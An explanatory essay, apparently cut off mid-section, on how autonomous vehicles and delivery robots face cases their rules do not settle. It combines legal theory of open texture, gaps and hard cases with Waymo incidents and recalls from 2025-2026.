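# How autonomous robots handle cases their rules do not settle

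## What it means for rules not to settle a case

An autonomous mobile robot, such as a driverless taxi, a pavement delivery robot or an uncrewed ship, moves through shared space without a person steering it. Traffic or maritime law governs its movements, the company that runs it gives it instructions, and its designers limit where and in what conditions it may work. Usually these rules, applied to what the robot knows about its surroundings, yield one permitted course of action. A case is unsettled when they do not.

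Suppose a driverless taxi on a two-lane street comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane. The centre line is solid, and the local traffic code forbids drivers to cross it except to pass an obstruction. A human driver would probably check for oncoming cars and pull round without thinking about the code. The taxi's software has more to work out, even when nothing is wrong with it. The van may be waiting in a queue and about to move off. If its driver is instead delivering a parcel, it is unclear whether a one-minute stop makes the van an "obstruction". The taxi's operator may have told it never to cross a solid line and also never to hold up the traffic behind. The delivery driver, on the way back, may also wave the taxi past without clear authority to do so.

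### What the robot has to work with

A mobile robot senses, predicts and plans many times a second. Sensing turns camera images and radar or laser returns into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "van" or "pedestrian", usually with a score for how well the label fits. Prediction estimates where those objects will be over the next few seconds. Planning generates candidate paths, discards those that break a rule or pass too close to something, and picks the best of the rest. In a road vehicle, the hardware and software that do this without a human driver make up the automated driving system. Some designs combine the stages in one trained network. Some of the rules then exist only as learned behavior, which makes it harder to find the point at which they failed to settle a case.

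A robot's rules come from the law, its operator and its operational design domain. The law sets speed limits, rights of way and the general duty of care. The operator sets the task and its conditions, such as collecting a passenger at a particular door or keeping off a certain street. The operational design domain is the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the makers designed the robot. A taxi's domain might cover certain districts of one city, on roads below a certain speed, outside heavy snow. Nobody vouches for the robot's safety beyond those limits, so it needs a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state to which a vehicle brings itself when it cannot or should not continue. A lay-by is a better place to stop than a live lane, but one is not always available.

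### Five kinds of doubt

Doubt can enter this process in five ways, and they call for different remedies.

| Kind of doubt | Where the trouble lies | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual doubt | The rule is clear, but the robot does not know whether the facts that trigger it are present | Low sun hides whether the lights on a school bus are flashing |
| Borderline word | The facts are clear, but it is open whether a word in the rule covers them | A delivery robot confined to "pavements" reaches the paved edge of a petrol station forecourt |
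| Gap | No rule gives an answer | A delivery robot finds a stranger in the lift and has no instruction about sharing lifts |
| Rule conflict | The robot cannot obey two applicable rules at once | A taxi must make way for an ambulance, and the only free space lies past a red light |
| Doubt about authority | It is unclear who may give the robot orders | A man in a reflective jacket signals a taxi into a closed street |

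Whether a doubt is legal or operational depends on whose rule is in question. Legal ambiguity is doubt about what the law requires of the robot in the case at hand, and operational ambiguity is doubt about what its task, its operator's instructions or its operating limits require. The taxi caught between the ambulance and the red light faces a legal ambiguity, since both duties come from traffic law, while the delivery robot at the lift faces an operational one. Gaps, conflicts and borderline words can each be legal or operational. Examples of borderline words are "obstruction" in a traffic code and "heavy rain" in an operational design domain. Doubt about authority is legal if the man in the jacket may be a police officer and operational if he may work for the taxi company. A legal rule can also conflict with an operational one, as when an operator's timetable requires more speed than the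 law allows. That case is settled, provided the robot has been built to rank the law above the timetable.

Factual doubt is neither legal nor operational in itself, because the rule's meaning is clear, but the robot still cannot tell which action is permitted. Better observation can resolve this kind of doubt. The taxi, for example, can creep forward until the school bus blocks the sun. A better camera would not establish whether a one-minute stop makes a van an obstruction, because that depends on what the rule means.

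### Open texture

The borderline word has the longest theoretical history of the five. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the notion of open texture, which is that general words have both clear instances and borderline ones that nobody decided in advance. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) put his definition in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether P holds of *a*. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, and a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Speakers had never decided what to call such things, so their use of "cat" and "gold" could not settle whether those words applied.

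Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them in a fluctuating way, and a sharper rule can fix that. For example, Shapiro and Roberts suggest decreeing that a man counts as tall from 1.835 metres upwards. Open texture remains after such decrees, because nobody knows beforehand what the next doubt about a word will be. A robot's designer can make "near the kerb" more precise by writing "within 30 centimetres of the kerb", but that does not settle what counts as the kerb on a street that has a row of planters where the kerb should be.

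Rules often fail to settle a case because something everyone took for granted is no longer true. Shapiro and Roberts borrow an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" was easy to apply until technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it. Driverless vehicles have made "driver" hard to apply in a similar way. A rule that requires the driver to get out and exchange details after a collision presupposes that somebody is in the car.

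How far open texture extends is in dispute. Many philosophers exempt natural kinds such as gold, because they think science will eventually establish where their boundaries lie. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics behind this, but they find Waismann's thesis intuitively right for artefacts such as cars and tables. Exempting natural kinds would therefore do little to help people who write rules for robots, since traffic law consists largely of words for artefacts and social roles. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, makes a more serious criticism, that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The cat example supports this criticism, since it begins with whether one could ever be certain that a cat is next door and then shifts to whether the giant creature would still be a cat. The first question involves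 factual doubt, while the second is about a borderline word. A robot that treats them alike will keep collecting sensor data on a question that sensor data cannot answer.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known legal example of this idea comes from an exchange between two jurists, H.L.A. Hart of Oxford and Lon Fuller of Harvard. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate rules, and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. Deduction cannot settle the cases in the penumbra, so somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

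Longer and more careful rules would not solve this problem, for two reasons that Hart (1961) gave in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. First, rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of circumstances. Second, their aim is therefore indeterminate in the cases they did not foresee. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet is worth the exclusion of cars and buses, but it never considered whether quiet is also worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Even a cleverer reading of the rule cannot recover a decision the council did not make.

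Hart also described how a rule-maker can ignore this, freeze the meaning of a word, and declare certain features of the plain case necessary and sufficient. This makes the rule certain, but it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them. Engineers face pressure to do the same, because a planner needs some test for "obstruction" before it can run. An engineer who writes "stationary for more than 20 seconds" has chosen an answer for every van, hearse and broken-down bus the robot will ever meet. Sometimes that is the right choice. In Hart's account, every legal system compromises between rules that people can safely apply to themselves and issues left open for an informed official to settle later.

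Some law works through variable standards rather than rules that are clear except at the edges. Hart's leading example is due care in negligence. The law leaves individuals to strike a reasonable balance between the risk of harm and the burden of precautions, and they may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they struck it badly. A robot on the road is subject both to rules such as "Keep to this side", which has few doubtful applications, and to standards such as "Drive with due care", which has many, even in ordinary traffic.

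In the same chapter, Hart remarks that a person with a clear rule is spared the alternative of "choosing at his peril or seeking further authoritative guidance". When the rule does not settle the case, a robot faces the same two options as a person. Engineers call the second option deferral, which means handing a decision to a person instead of making it. One form of deferral is remote assistance, in which a distant person gives information or advice to a robot that continues to control its own movement. In remote driving, by contrast, the distant person works the steering and brakes. A remote assistant may tell the taxi that the van has been abandoned and that the taxi may go round it, but the taxi still judges the gap in the oncoming traffic.

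Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged Hart's account of easy cases, the part that seemed most secure. He asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense of the word, yet it is far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller held that easy cases are easy because of the rule's purpose. Whether the rule is there to preserve quiet or to protect people out for a stroll, a noisy car defeats that purpose, and we see this so quickly that we think the word "vehicle" settled the case.

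His other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another man has laid out a blanket and pillow for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the law covers only the passenger. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the man with the pillow and freed the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and he plainly expects the answer to be no.

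A post on the law blog Balkinization (2008) defends Hart, pointing out that he needed only the modest claim that judges can apply the law by meaning alone in at least some cases. It adds that nobody calls a pushchair a vehicle, even if a dictionary definition might include it. That seems right, and the truck does not refute it. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, treats the dispute as being about how formal law should be, which different legal systems may decide differently. A system can choose to apply its rules literally and accept some silly results in exchange for predictability.

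The truck on the pedestal shows that a rule can leave a case unsettled even when its wording fits the object perfectly. The natural way to make a robot notice its own difficulties is to have it watch for labels that fit badly. This method would catch the roller skates but miss the truck, because a vision system would label it "truck" with near-total confidence.

### Gaps, and two things that resemble them

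Hart and Fuller argued about what a rule covers. In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used logic to define what it means for a whole set of rules to have a gap. They start with a list of the properties that matter. If there are *n* properties, each either present or absent, they combine into 2ⁿ generic cases. The rules link generic cases to solutions, such as "obligatory" or "forbidden". In the legal philosopher Jorge Luis Rodríguez's simplified statement, a normative gap is a case that the system links to no solution.

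The delivery robot at the lift is an example. Suppose the relevant properties are whether the lift is occupied and whether it has a staff-only sign, which gives four cases. The operator has written two instructions: enter an empty lift with no sign, and never enter a lift with a sign.

| | No staff-only sign | Staff-only sign |
|---|---|---|
| Lift empty | Enter | Do not enter |
| Lift occupied | (no solution) | Do not enter |

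The blank cell is a normative gap, which anyone can find by checking the instructions on paper before the robot leaves the depot. If the operator had written another rule that linked one of these cases to both "enter" and "do not enter", the cell would contain a rule conflict.

*Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* (2006) sets out Alchourrón and Bulygin's distinction between this and two problems that arise only when somebody applies the rules to a particular event. In a gap of knowledge, which corresponds to factual doubt, we cannot tell which generic case the event falls under because we don't know enough of the facts, as when the lift door is half shut and the robot cannot see inside. In a gap of recognition, which corresponds to the borderline word, we know the facts but a concept is too vague, as when there is a dog in the lift and "occupied" may or may not include dogs.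 Filling in the blank cell would not help with either. The scheme does not cover doubt about authority, such as whether a stranger's order belongs among the rules, because it starts from a fixed list of rules.

Alchourrón and Bulygin regarded vagueness as a limit on our knowledge. On their view, a complete system has a correct answer for every individual case, even when we cannot find it. The 2006 article objects that this makes a gap of recognition just another gap of knowledge, so the distinction loses its point. The objection is fair as philosophy, but the distinction is still useful in engineering, because a robot can open the lift door further to gather missing facts, but more facts will not settle whether a vague word like "occupied" applies.

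Barca (2020), in *Mind the (legal) gap*, credits Alchourrón and Bulygin with showing that the maxim "whatever the law does not forbid, it permits" cannot prove every legal system free of gaps. If "permits" means only that no rule forbids the act, the maxim is a tautology and the blank cell stays blank. If it means that some rule allows the act, the maxim is false wherever there is a gap. Barca also reports that the legal theorists Juan Ruiz Manero and Juan Carlos Bayón have since defended a reinterpreted version of the maxim, so the debate continues. An engineer can write a closing rule into the software, such as "go where nothing forbids it" or "stop where nothing permits it". Every cell then has an entry, but the rule fills the cells in the way Hart warned about, by giving one answer for situations nobody has looked at.

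### Whether hard cases have right answers

The account so far assumes that the law sometimes has no answer. Ronald Dworkin, a persistent critic of Hart, denied that the examples show this. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagines a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid, and two men who sign a contract on a Sunday. Both the community and the legislators are divided over whether that counts as sacrilege. Dworkin replies that a question can be controversial and still have an answer. Historians disagree about whether Richard III murdered the princes, but nobody infers that there is no fact of the matter. Lawyers likewise speak as if a contract must be either valid or not valid, even when they cannot agree which.

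In a 1967 essay quoted in the university course notes *Dworkin on Hart*, Dworkin suggested that legal obligations can arise from principles as well as from established rules. An obligation would then exist whenever binding principles support it more strongly than they oppose it. So when a rule does not settle a case, the principles behind it may still favour one side. Dworkin accepted that the principles might sometimes be evenly balanced, but thought this rare in a mature legal system.

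His argument succeeds against anyone who reasons from "experts disagree" to "there is no answer", but it does less to show that an answer exists. Lawyers talk as if every contract were either valid or invalid, which is evidence that they assume so. A positivist can accept this and still deny that the law always makes a contract one or the other. Whether it does depends on whether the best justification of the rules is itself part of the law, which Hart's followers and Dworkin's still dispute.

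Dworkin also distinguishes two sources of discretion, and the distinction applies well to operators' instructions. The law may grant a judge discretion, as when a statute allows a sentence of three to five years, or the judge may have it by default, because the law stipulates nothing and he must do what he can. Similarly, an operator who writes "use either entrance" has given the robot discretion, while one who never thought about entrances has left it without guidance. The robot may behave the same way in both cases, but only in the first has someone decided that either entrance is acceptable.

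A robot has to recognise a hard case whether Hart or Dworkin is right. If Hart is right, the law holds no answer in the penumbra, so someone has to choose, and it matters whether the robot is the proper party to do so. If Dworkin is right, an answer exists, but finding it means weighing principles against one another, a task for which he invented a judge with superhuman powers named Hercules. Applying the nearest literal rule is the wrong procedure on both accounts. The two theories also differ little in practice for someone trying to comply. *Dworkin on Hart* observes that such a person can be as much in the dark when judges apply principles as when they make new law. Even a robot with a language model that argues points of law well would still have to notice that a case needed arguing.

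Legal theory gives little help with recognising when a case is hard. In an article on hard cases, Galeza complains that Dworkin never identifies their characteristics or tells judges how to recognise one. A human judge can manage without this guidance because the lawyers on each side usually point out the difficulty, but a delivery robot on a pavement has no such prompting.

### Missed cases and needless questions

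A robot that tries to recognise unsettled cases can make two kinds of error. A missed case is an unsettled case that the robot treats as settled. A robot taxi, for example, might pick one interpretation of its rules and drive on, which may or may not cause harm. A needless question is a request for help in a case that the robot could have settled correctly itself. It takes up half a minute of a remote assistant's time and delays both the passenger and the traffic behind the taxi.

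Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Suppose the robot gives every situation a doubt score and sends a question whenever the score passes a threshold. The score is imperfect, so some settled cases, such as a plain situation in bad light, score high, and some unsettled ones, such as Fuller's truck, would score low. Lowering the threshold makes the robot ask about more of the unsettled cases, but also about more of the settled ones.

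Suppose a robot's rules do not settle 20 of 1,000 encounters, and it can handle the other 980 correctly alone. With a high threshold, it flags 14 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 980, so it misses 6 cases and asks 49 needless questions. With a lower threshold, it flags 19 of the 20 and 20 per cent of the 980, so it misses 1 case and asks 196 needless questions. The robot therefore catches five more unsettled cases with the lower threshold but asks 147 more needless questions.

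Even at the high threshold, needless questions outnumber useful ones, 49 to 14, because settled cases are much more common than unsettled ones. The same imbalance exists in law, where most applications of most rules raise no difficulty. Schauer recalls that Karl Llewellyn, one of the American realists Hart was attacking, thought litigated cases were about as representative of legal life as sleeping sickness is of ordinary health. Raising the detector's threshold reduces needless questions but misses more unsettled cases, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the robot needs a score that better separates settled cases from unsettled ones.

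## How unsettled cases arise on streets and pavements

Public knowledge of unsettled cases comes mostly from bystanders' videos, police statements and the recall notices that companies must file with regulators when they find a safety defect. Much of it concerns Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. According to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026), Waymo runs driverless cars in 11 US cities, where bystanders can film them in odd situations. The record is therefore a poor guide for comparing companies. It is more useful for identifying the kinds of situation that cause trouble, which repeatedly include emergency scenes, police directing traffic and roadworks.

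### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles. NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" over several months of these vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and some had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, told developers to put resources into the problem at once and announced meetings with them by the end of the month. NHTSA added in its press release about the letter, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles.

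Morrison also wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Engineers use that term for situations at the limits of what a system will meet, which developers may be tempted to leave until later. The size of the fleets supports his claim, since a private motorist may come across a working fire crew a few times a year, but a company with thousands of cars on the road probably meets one every day. Morrison gave no figures, so his letter shows that the failures recur but not what share of emergency scenes go wrong.

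Emergency scenes are common, but no two look alike. At one, a fire engine stands across two lanes with a hose running to the kerb. At another, a single officer has left a patrol car at an angle and gone into a house. A developer can be certain that its cars will meet such scenes but still be unable to list them in advance. Hart described the same difficulty for legislators, but on the street it arises every day.

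NHTSA's letter describes the failures as a "functional insufficiency". In the international safety standard ISO 21448, that phrase covers both a specification that leaves something out and a component that performs too poorly, such as a camera that cannot see through smoke. The complaint therefore covers both cars whose rules did not address the scene and cars that never detected it. The letter's examples also involve different kinds of doubt. A car in an ambulance's path may face a rule conflict if it can only clear the road by running a red light. Smoke can create factual doubt by hiding what is ahead. A car that drives into an emergency scene may have met a borderline case, because it is often unclear where the scene begins until somebody puts out tape or cones.

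Traffic codes give little guidance in some street scenes. In December 2025 a Waymo drove through a standoff in Los Angeles while police officers held a suspect at gunpoint, according to Police1's *Video: Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. If nobody has closed the road or signalled to the car, driving on may break no ordinary traffic rule except the general duty of care. A human driver would stop well short because of the guns.

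In other situations, every option breaks a rule. On 30 August 2025, a grass fire closed Interstate 280, a freeway south of San Francisco, and a Waymo was among the vehicles caught behind the closure, the local newspaper The Almanac reported in *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). According to a later summary in The Almanac, the car tried to drive along the shoulder, apparently to avoid the traffic. It then had to reverse out of the way of drivers who were using the shoulder to get back to the nearest exit. Eventually a California Highway Patrol officer phoned Waymo's dispatch centre, which authorised him to take the wheel. He drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot.

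The fire had closed the road ahead, and ordinary freeway rules forbid driving on the shoulder, driving against the traffic and parking in a lane. The other drivers were able to leave because they understood that the closure had suspended some of those rules. The CHP stressed that the Waymo was never in autonomous mode while it travelled the wrong way. A person with authority had decided that it should go that way and had driven it himself.

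### Signals that people improvise

On 6 November 2026 the CHP ran a traffic break on the northbound side of the same freeway. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across the lanes in front of traffic to slow it or hold it back while somebody deals with a hazard ahead. There may be no sign, traffic light or spoken instruction, so drivers have to understand from the patrol cars' movements that they may not pass.

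A Waymo reached the traffic break near John Daly Boulevard and began to move around it. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes the car edging toward an opening beside the patrol cars, then hesitating until a patrol car swerved into the gap. The CHP confirmed that several officers had used their vehicles to block the Waymo, which then stayed back with the rest of the traffic. The agency had not been in touch with Waymo about the incident, so the officers handled the car on their own.

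Accounts of the episode differ. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes the car trying to speed past in the left lane, while Potter describes it edging forward. Jalopnik also attributes the traffic break to a construction vehicle and workers on the freeway, whereas the CHP attributed it to debris. Richman, in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic*, notes that a copy of the video shared on Reddit is labelled as sped up, which would make the car's driving look more aggressive than it was.

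The doubt in this case is mainly about authority. The car's software could have labelled every object correctly, and got every speed and position right, and still have gone wrong. An open lane beside a slow vehicle normally means that overtaking is allowed, and a vehicle swinging from lane to lane looks like one to leave behind. The software needed to recognise that this movement, by these vehicles, was an order. Correct labels would not have been enough for that, just as they would not settle the case of Fuller's truck on its pedestal.

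The officers' remedy worked because it removed the ambiguity. A patrol car that fills the gap is an obstacle, and software can stop for an obstacle without any information about police powers. It was still not a good way to communicate, because officers had to put their own cars in front of a moving vehicle during a manoeuvre meant to protect people further up the road.

Hand signals raise the different problem of how long an order lasts. On 19 November 2026, after a collision, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. In a Reuters story carried as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Waymo followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway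 lanes* describes the recall as concerning cars that did not follow manual commands, which would be a different fault. Reuters' description of the collision is more specific.

On that description, the car had already accepted the officer's authority and read at least one gesture correctly. A traffic light stays green for as long as the permission lasts, but a wave of the hand is over in a second, and everyone involved assumes that it holds until the next one. If a lorry passes between the officer and the car, the officer may meanwhile have raised a palm to stop the car. Whether that has happened is a factual doubt. What the car should do until it can see the officer again is a gap, unless somebody has written a rule for it. The published description fits both a car that kept going after the officer had withdrawn permission and one that braked in the middle of the junction when it lost sight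 of him. A good driver would remember the last instruction, slow down, and look for the officer and the cross traffic before committing.

### Construction zones

Roadworks leave several sets of instructions on the same stretch of road. The highway authority painted the lane lines years ago for the usual layout. This week a contractor put up a sign announcing a closed ramp, and this evening a crew set out cones that cut diagonally across the painted lines. In the car's stored map, the ramp is open and the lane runs straight on. Each of these was correct at the time. According to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*, the car has to work out what counts as a lane, barrier, sign or hazard after its map has stopped matching the road.

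Human drivers resolve most such contradictions by an unspoken rule that temporary instructions override permanent ones. They also know that a row of cones marks a closure, even though the gaps between cones may be several metres wide, enough for a car to pass. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find a clear path between two of them. To stay out of the closed area, it has to join the cones into a line and treat that line as a barrier.

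NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in the spring of 2026. In one event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April, cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off an adjacent lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The recall was a software update, since Waymo owns all the cars.

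According to the filing, the cause was software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A failure to recognise the zone means the software missed the facts that trigger a clear rule. But if its priorities were wrong, it may have recognised the closure, weighed it against another danger and chosen the closed lane. In that case, the software settled a conflict between rules badly, and better cameras would not have helped.

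A passenger's account from the same month shows how the wrong priority could arise. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home to San Francisco when traffic began to squeeze together at a merge. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he describes the car trying to merge while other cars were "all over the place", then accelerating to highway speed down the construction lane for roughly 20 seconds. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone*, he says there were signs and lights, and that the car drove through the cones. A highway patrol car chased the Waymo, and someone shouted at it to stop. If the software gave great weight to keeping clear of other vehicles, it would have rated the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place on the road. This is conjecture, but it matches both his account and the filing.

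In the first version of its filing, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised software that would better avoid construction zones and detect when a car was inside one. It also promised additional operational protocols, which it did not describe. According to the amended version of 2 July, the updated software recognises construction zones better and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it "may be" in a construction zone, so the software no longer has to be sure before acting. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that enter such a zone, and it resumed freeway service on 25 June.

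The failures recurred in early November, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Published dates for the entries differ, and SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* puts one on 5 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing the Burlingame closure and the traffic break on Interstate 280. A DMV spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents followed corrective actions taken after those of 18 May. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

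Waymo filed a further recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November, before it had a remedy. It attributed the events to unusual circumstances and said that they had involved no injuries or crashes. The software may have failed in November for the same reason as in May or for a new one. Two rounds of fixes in 2026, each aimed at construction zones the cars had already entered, did not stop cars from entering another. Waismann's point about definitions also applies to software updates, since each update deals with the doubts that people have met so far.

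### Robots on the pavement

A delivery robot is typically a wheeled box that travels at about walking pace. Unlike with a taxi, the law may never have decided what kind of thing it is. A 2020 Pennsylvania law classes delivery robots as pedestrians but also lets them use some roads at up to 25 miles an hour. Since April 2023, Japan has had a separate category for small, remotely operated vehicles that travel no faster than 6 kilometres an hour. These vehicles follow much the same rules as pedestrians but must give way to them. In England, the Highway Act of 1835 forbids people to drive carriages, trucks or sledges on the footpath beside a road. Whether a delivery robot counts as a carriage is the kind of question Hart raised when he asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers roller skates.

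The classification changes what the robot should do, most visibly where it leaves the pavement.

| Legal class | At a crossing | In a cycle lane |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | The robot waits for the pedestrian signal, and drivers owe it the priority they owe a person on foot | It normally has to keep out |
| Vehicle | It obeys the signals for vehicles and cannot claim a pedestrian's priority | It may enter only if the law treats it as a cycle or something similar, and it usually has to stay off the pavement as well |
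| Separate category | It has whatever priority the statute grants | It may enter if the statute allows it; if the statute is silent, there is a gap |

Suppose a robot reaches a marked crossing with no traffic lights as a car approaches. The driver should stop if the law classes the robot as a pedestrian, but the robot should wait if its legal category has no priority over cars. If the statute allows robots to use crossings but does not specify who has priority, a cautious robot and a polite driver may each wait for the other. Even where the statute is clear, a driver who has never read it will guess, so a robot that has priority cannot rely on the driver to stop.

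In September 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot crossed a police cordon near a high school in Hollywood, Los Angeles, after somebody lifted the tape, and continued past the officers. Serve said that a human operator had been guiding the robot through the junction, as operators usually did at street crossings, and that company policy forbade its robots to cross crime scenes.

Police tape is a clear instruction, and the operator's employer had a clear rule about it. The doubt was about who had raised the tape. An officer who raised it would have been giving the robot permission to enter, but a passer-by had no authority to do so. The two may be hard to tell apart through a small camera at knee height. Putting a person in charge of the robot did not remove the doubt, because the operator saw only the robot's camera feed.

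### What an outside observer cannot see

These incidents show what the robots did, but seldom whether a robot flagged any uncertainty before it acted. A bystander's video of the seven cars that drove between the cones in May would look the same whether the cameras failed to pick out the cones, the software detected them but did not classify them as a closure, or the software recognised the closure but ranked it below the danger from merging traffic. It would also look the same if the software had flagged uncertainty, sent a question to a remote assistant and carried on while it waited.

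The remedies differ, however. If the car fails to detect the cones, it needs better sensors or more training data for its perception system. If it detects them but treats the way between them as open, it has missed an unsettled case and needs a better way of noticing one. If the ranking is wrong, the rules need to change. If nobody answers a question in time, the remedy is more staff or an earlier stop. An engineer who knows only that the car entered the zone cannot choose among these remedies.

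Stops are just as hard to interpret. Bender reported in *Waymo self-driving car interrupts Harris’ motorcade in San Francisco* that in 2024 a Waymo failed to complete a U-turn in the city and held up the motorcade of Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, until police drove it away. The car may have detected a situation beyond its rules and requested help, or its planner may have had no acceptable paths left. Onlookers could tell equally little about why cars froze at dark traffic lights in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025. The hesitation that Potter saw in the video from Interstate 280 might have come from uncertainty about the police, or the software might have been recalculating as the opening narrowed.

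Recall filings come closest to showing what happened inside the software, because the company that writes them has the cars' logs. Waymo's filing on flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that on faster roads a car might "slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. The software detected the possible danger but responded wrongly. The recall followed incidents in April 2026, including one in which somebody had to pull an unoccupied Waymo out of high water, as Traffic Technology Today reported. Without the filing, it would look as if a car standing in a flood had failed to detect the water. The construction-zone filing is less helpful because its "and/or" leaves open how many of the seven cars failed to recognise the zone and how many misjudged its importance.

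Routine reporting does not show when a car's software was in doubt. California's annual account of tests on its roads records the mileage and the incidents in which a safety driver took control, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). An intervention shows that the driver was worried, not that the software was in doubt. Cars with nobody aboard cannot produce such entries, and nearly half of the 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 were driverless, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Even a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society admitted not knowing what Waymo's system does while it waits for remote assistance.

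The public record is also selective. People film a robot that drives through a cordon, but few would film one that interprets the tape correctly and goes round the block. Nobody can therefore use these incidents to calculate how often robots meet unsettled cases or what share they miss.

For these reasons, the table below classifies cases by the situation each robot was in, which outsiders can judge, rather than by what its software registered. The Phoenix ramps may not belong on the list. If the signs were plainly visible, the rule and the facts were both clear, so the case was settled and the cars failed to perceive it.

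| What happened | What the robot did | What was in doubt | What a competent person would have relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews closed freeway ramps in Phoenix for planned work, April 2026 | Waymos drove past the closure signs | Perhaps nothing; at most, factual doubt about whether the ramp was open | The temporary sign, over habit or a map |
| Cones closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Seven Waymos drove between the cones | Factual doubt about the closure, or a conflict between obeying it and avoiding other hazards | The convention that a row of cones is a wall, and the sight of people working |
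| Patrol cars held back traffic on Interstate 280, November 2026 | A Waymo tried to get round them | Authority: whether the patrol cars' movements were an order | The knowledge that police who weave across every lane want everyone to stay behind |
| Something hid an officer who was directing traffic, 2026 | A Waymo followed his directions and was then in a collision | Factual doubt about his latest signal, and a gap about how long the earlier one held | The last signal, a lower speed and a fresh look for the officer |
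| A grass fire closed Interstate 280, August 2025 | A Waymo tried the shoulder, then reversed for cars coming back along it | Rule conflict: every way out broke a freeway rule | The example of other drivers, and directions from the police |
| Police held a suspect at gunpoint in Los Angeles, December 2025 | A Waymo drove through the scene | A gap in the specific traffic rules, if nobody had closed the street | The evident danger |
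| Water covered a fast road, April 2026 | Waymo's software could slow a car without stopping it | Factual doubt about whether the car could get through | The habit of not driving into water of unknown depth |
| Somebody lifted police tape in Hollywood, September 2022 | A delivery robot under an operator's guidance went through | Authority: whether the person who lifted the tape could give permission | A word from an officer |

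## Writing rules so that their limits show

A car's log can show whether its software flagged a case as uncertain only if the software had a way to do so. That depends largely on how engineers wrote the rules into it. Engineers formalise a traffic rule by rewriting it in a form that a program can check against the car's movements. They can write the formalised rule to return "allowed" or "not allowed" for every situation, including those that the original wording does not settle, or they can have it return a different result for those situations.

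### From a sentence to a test

Under the German traffic code, drivers must generally stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if it brakes suddenly. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, working with a carmaker and a law firm, formalised this rule and 110 others for motorway driving. They describe the work in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022).

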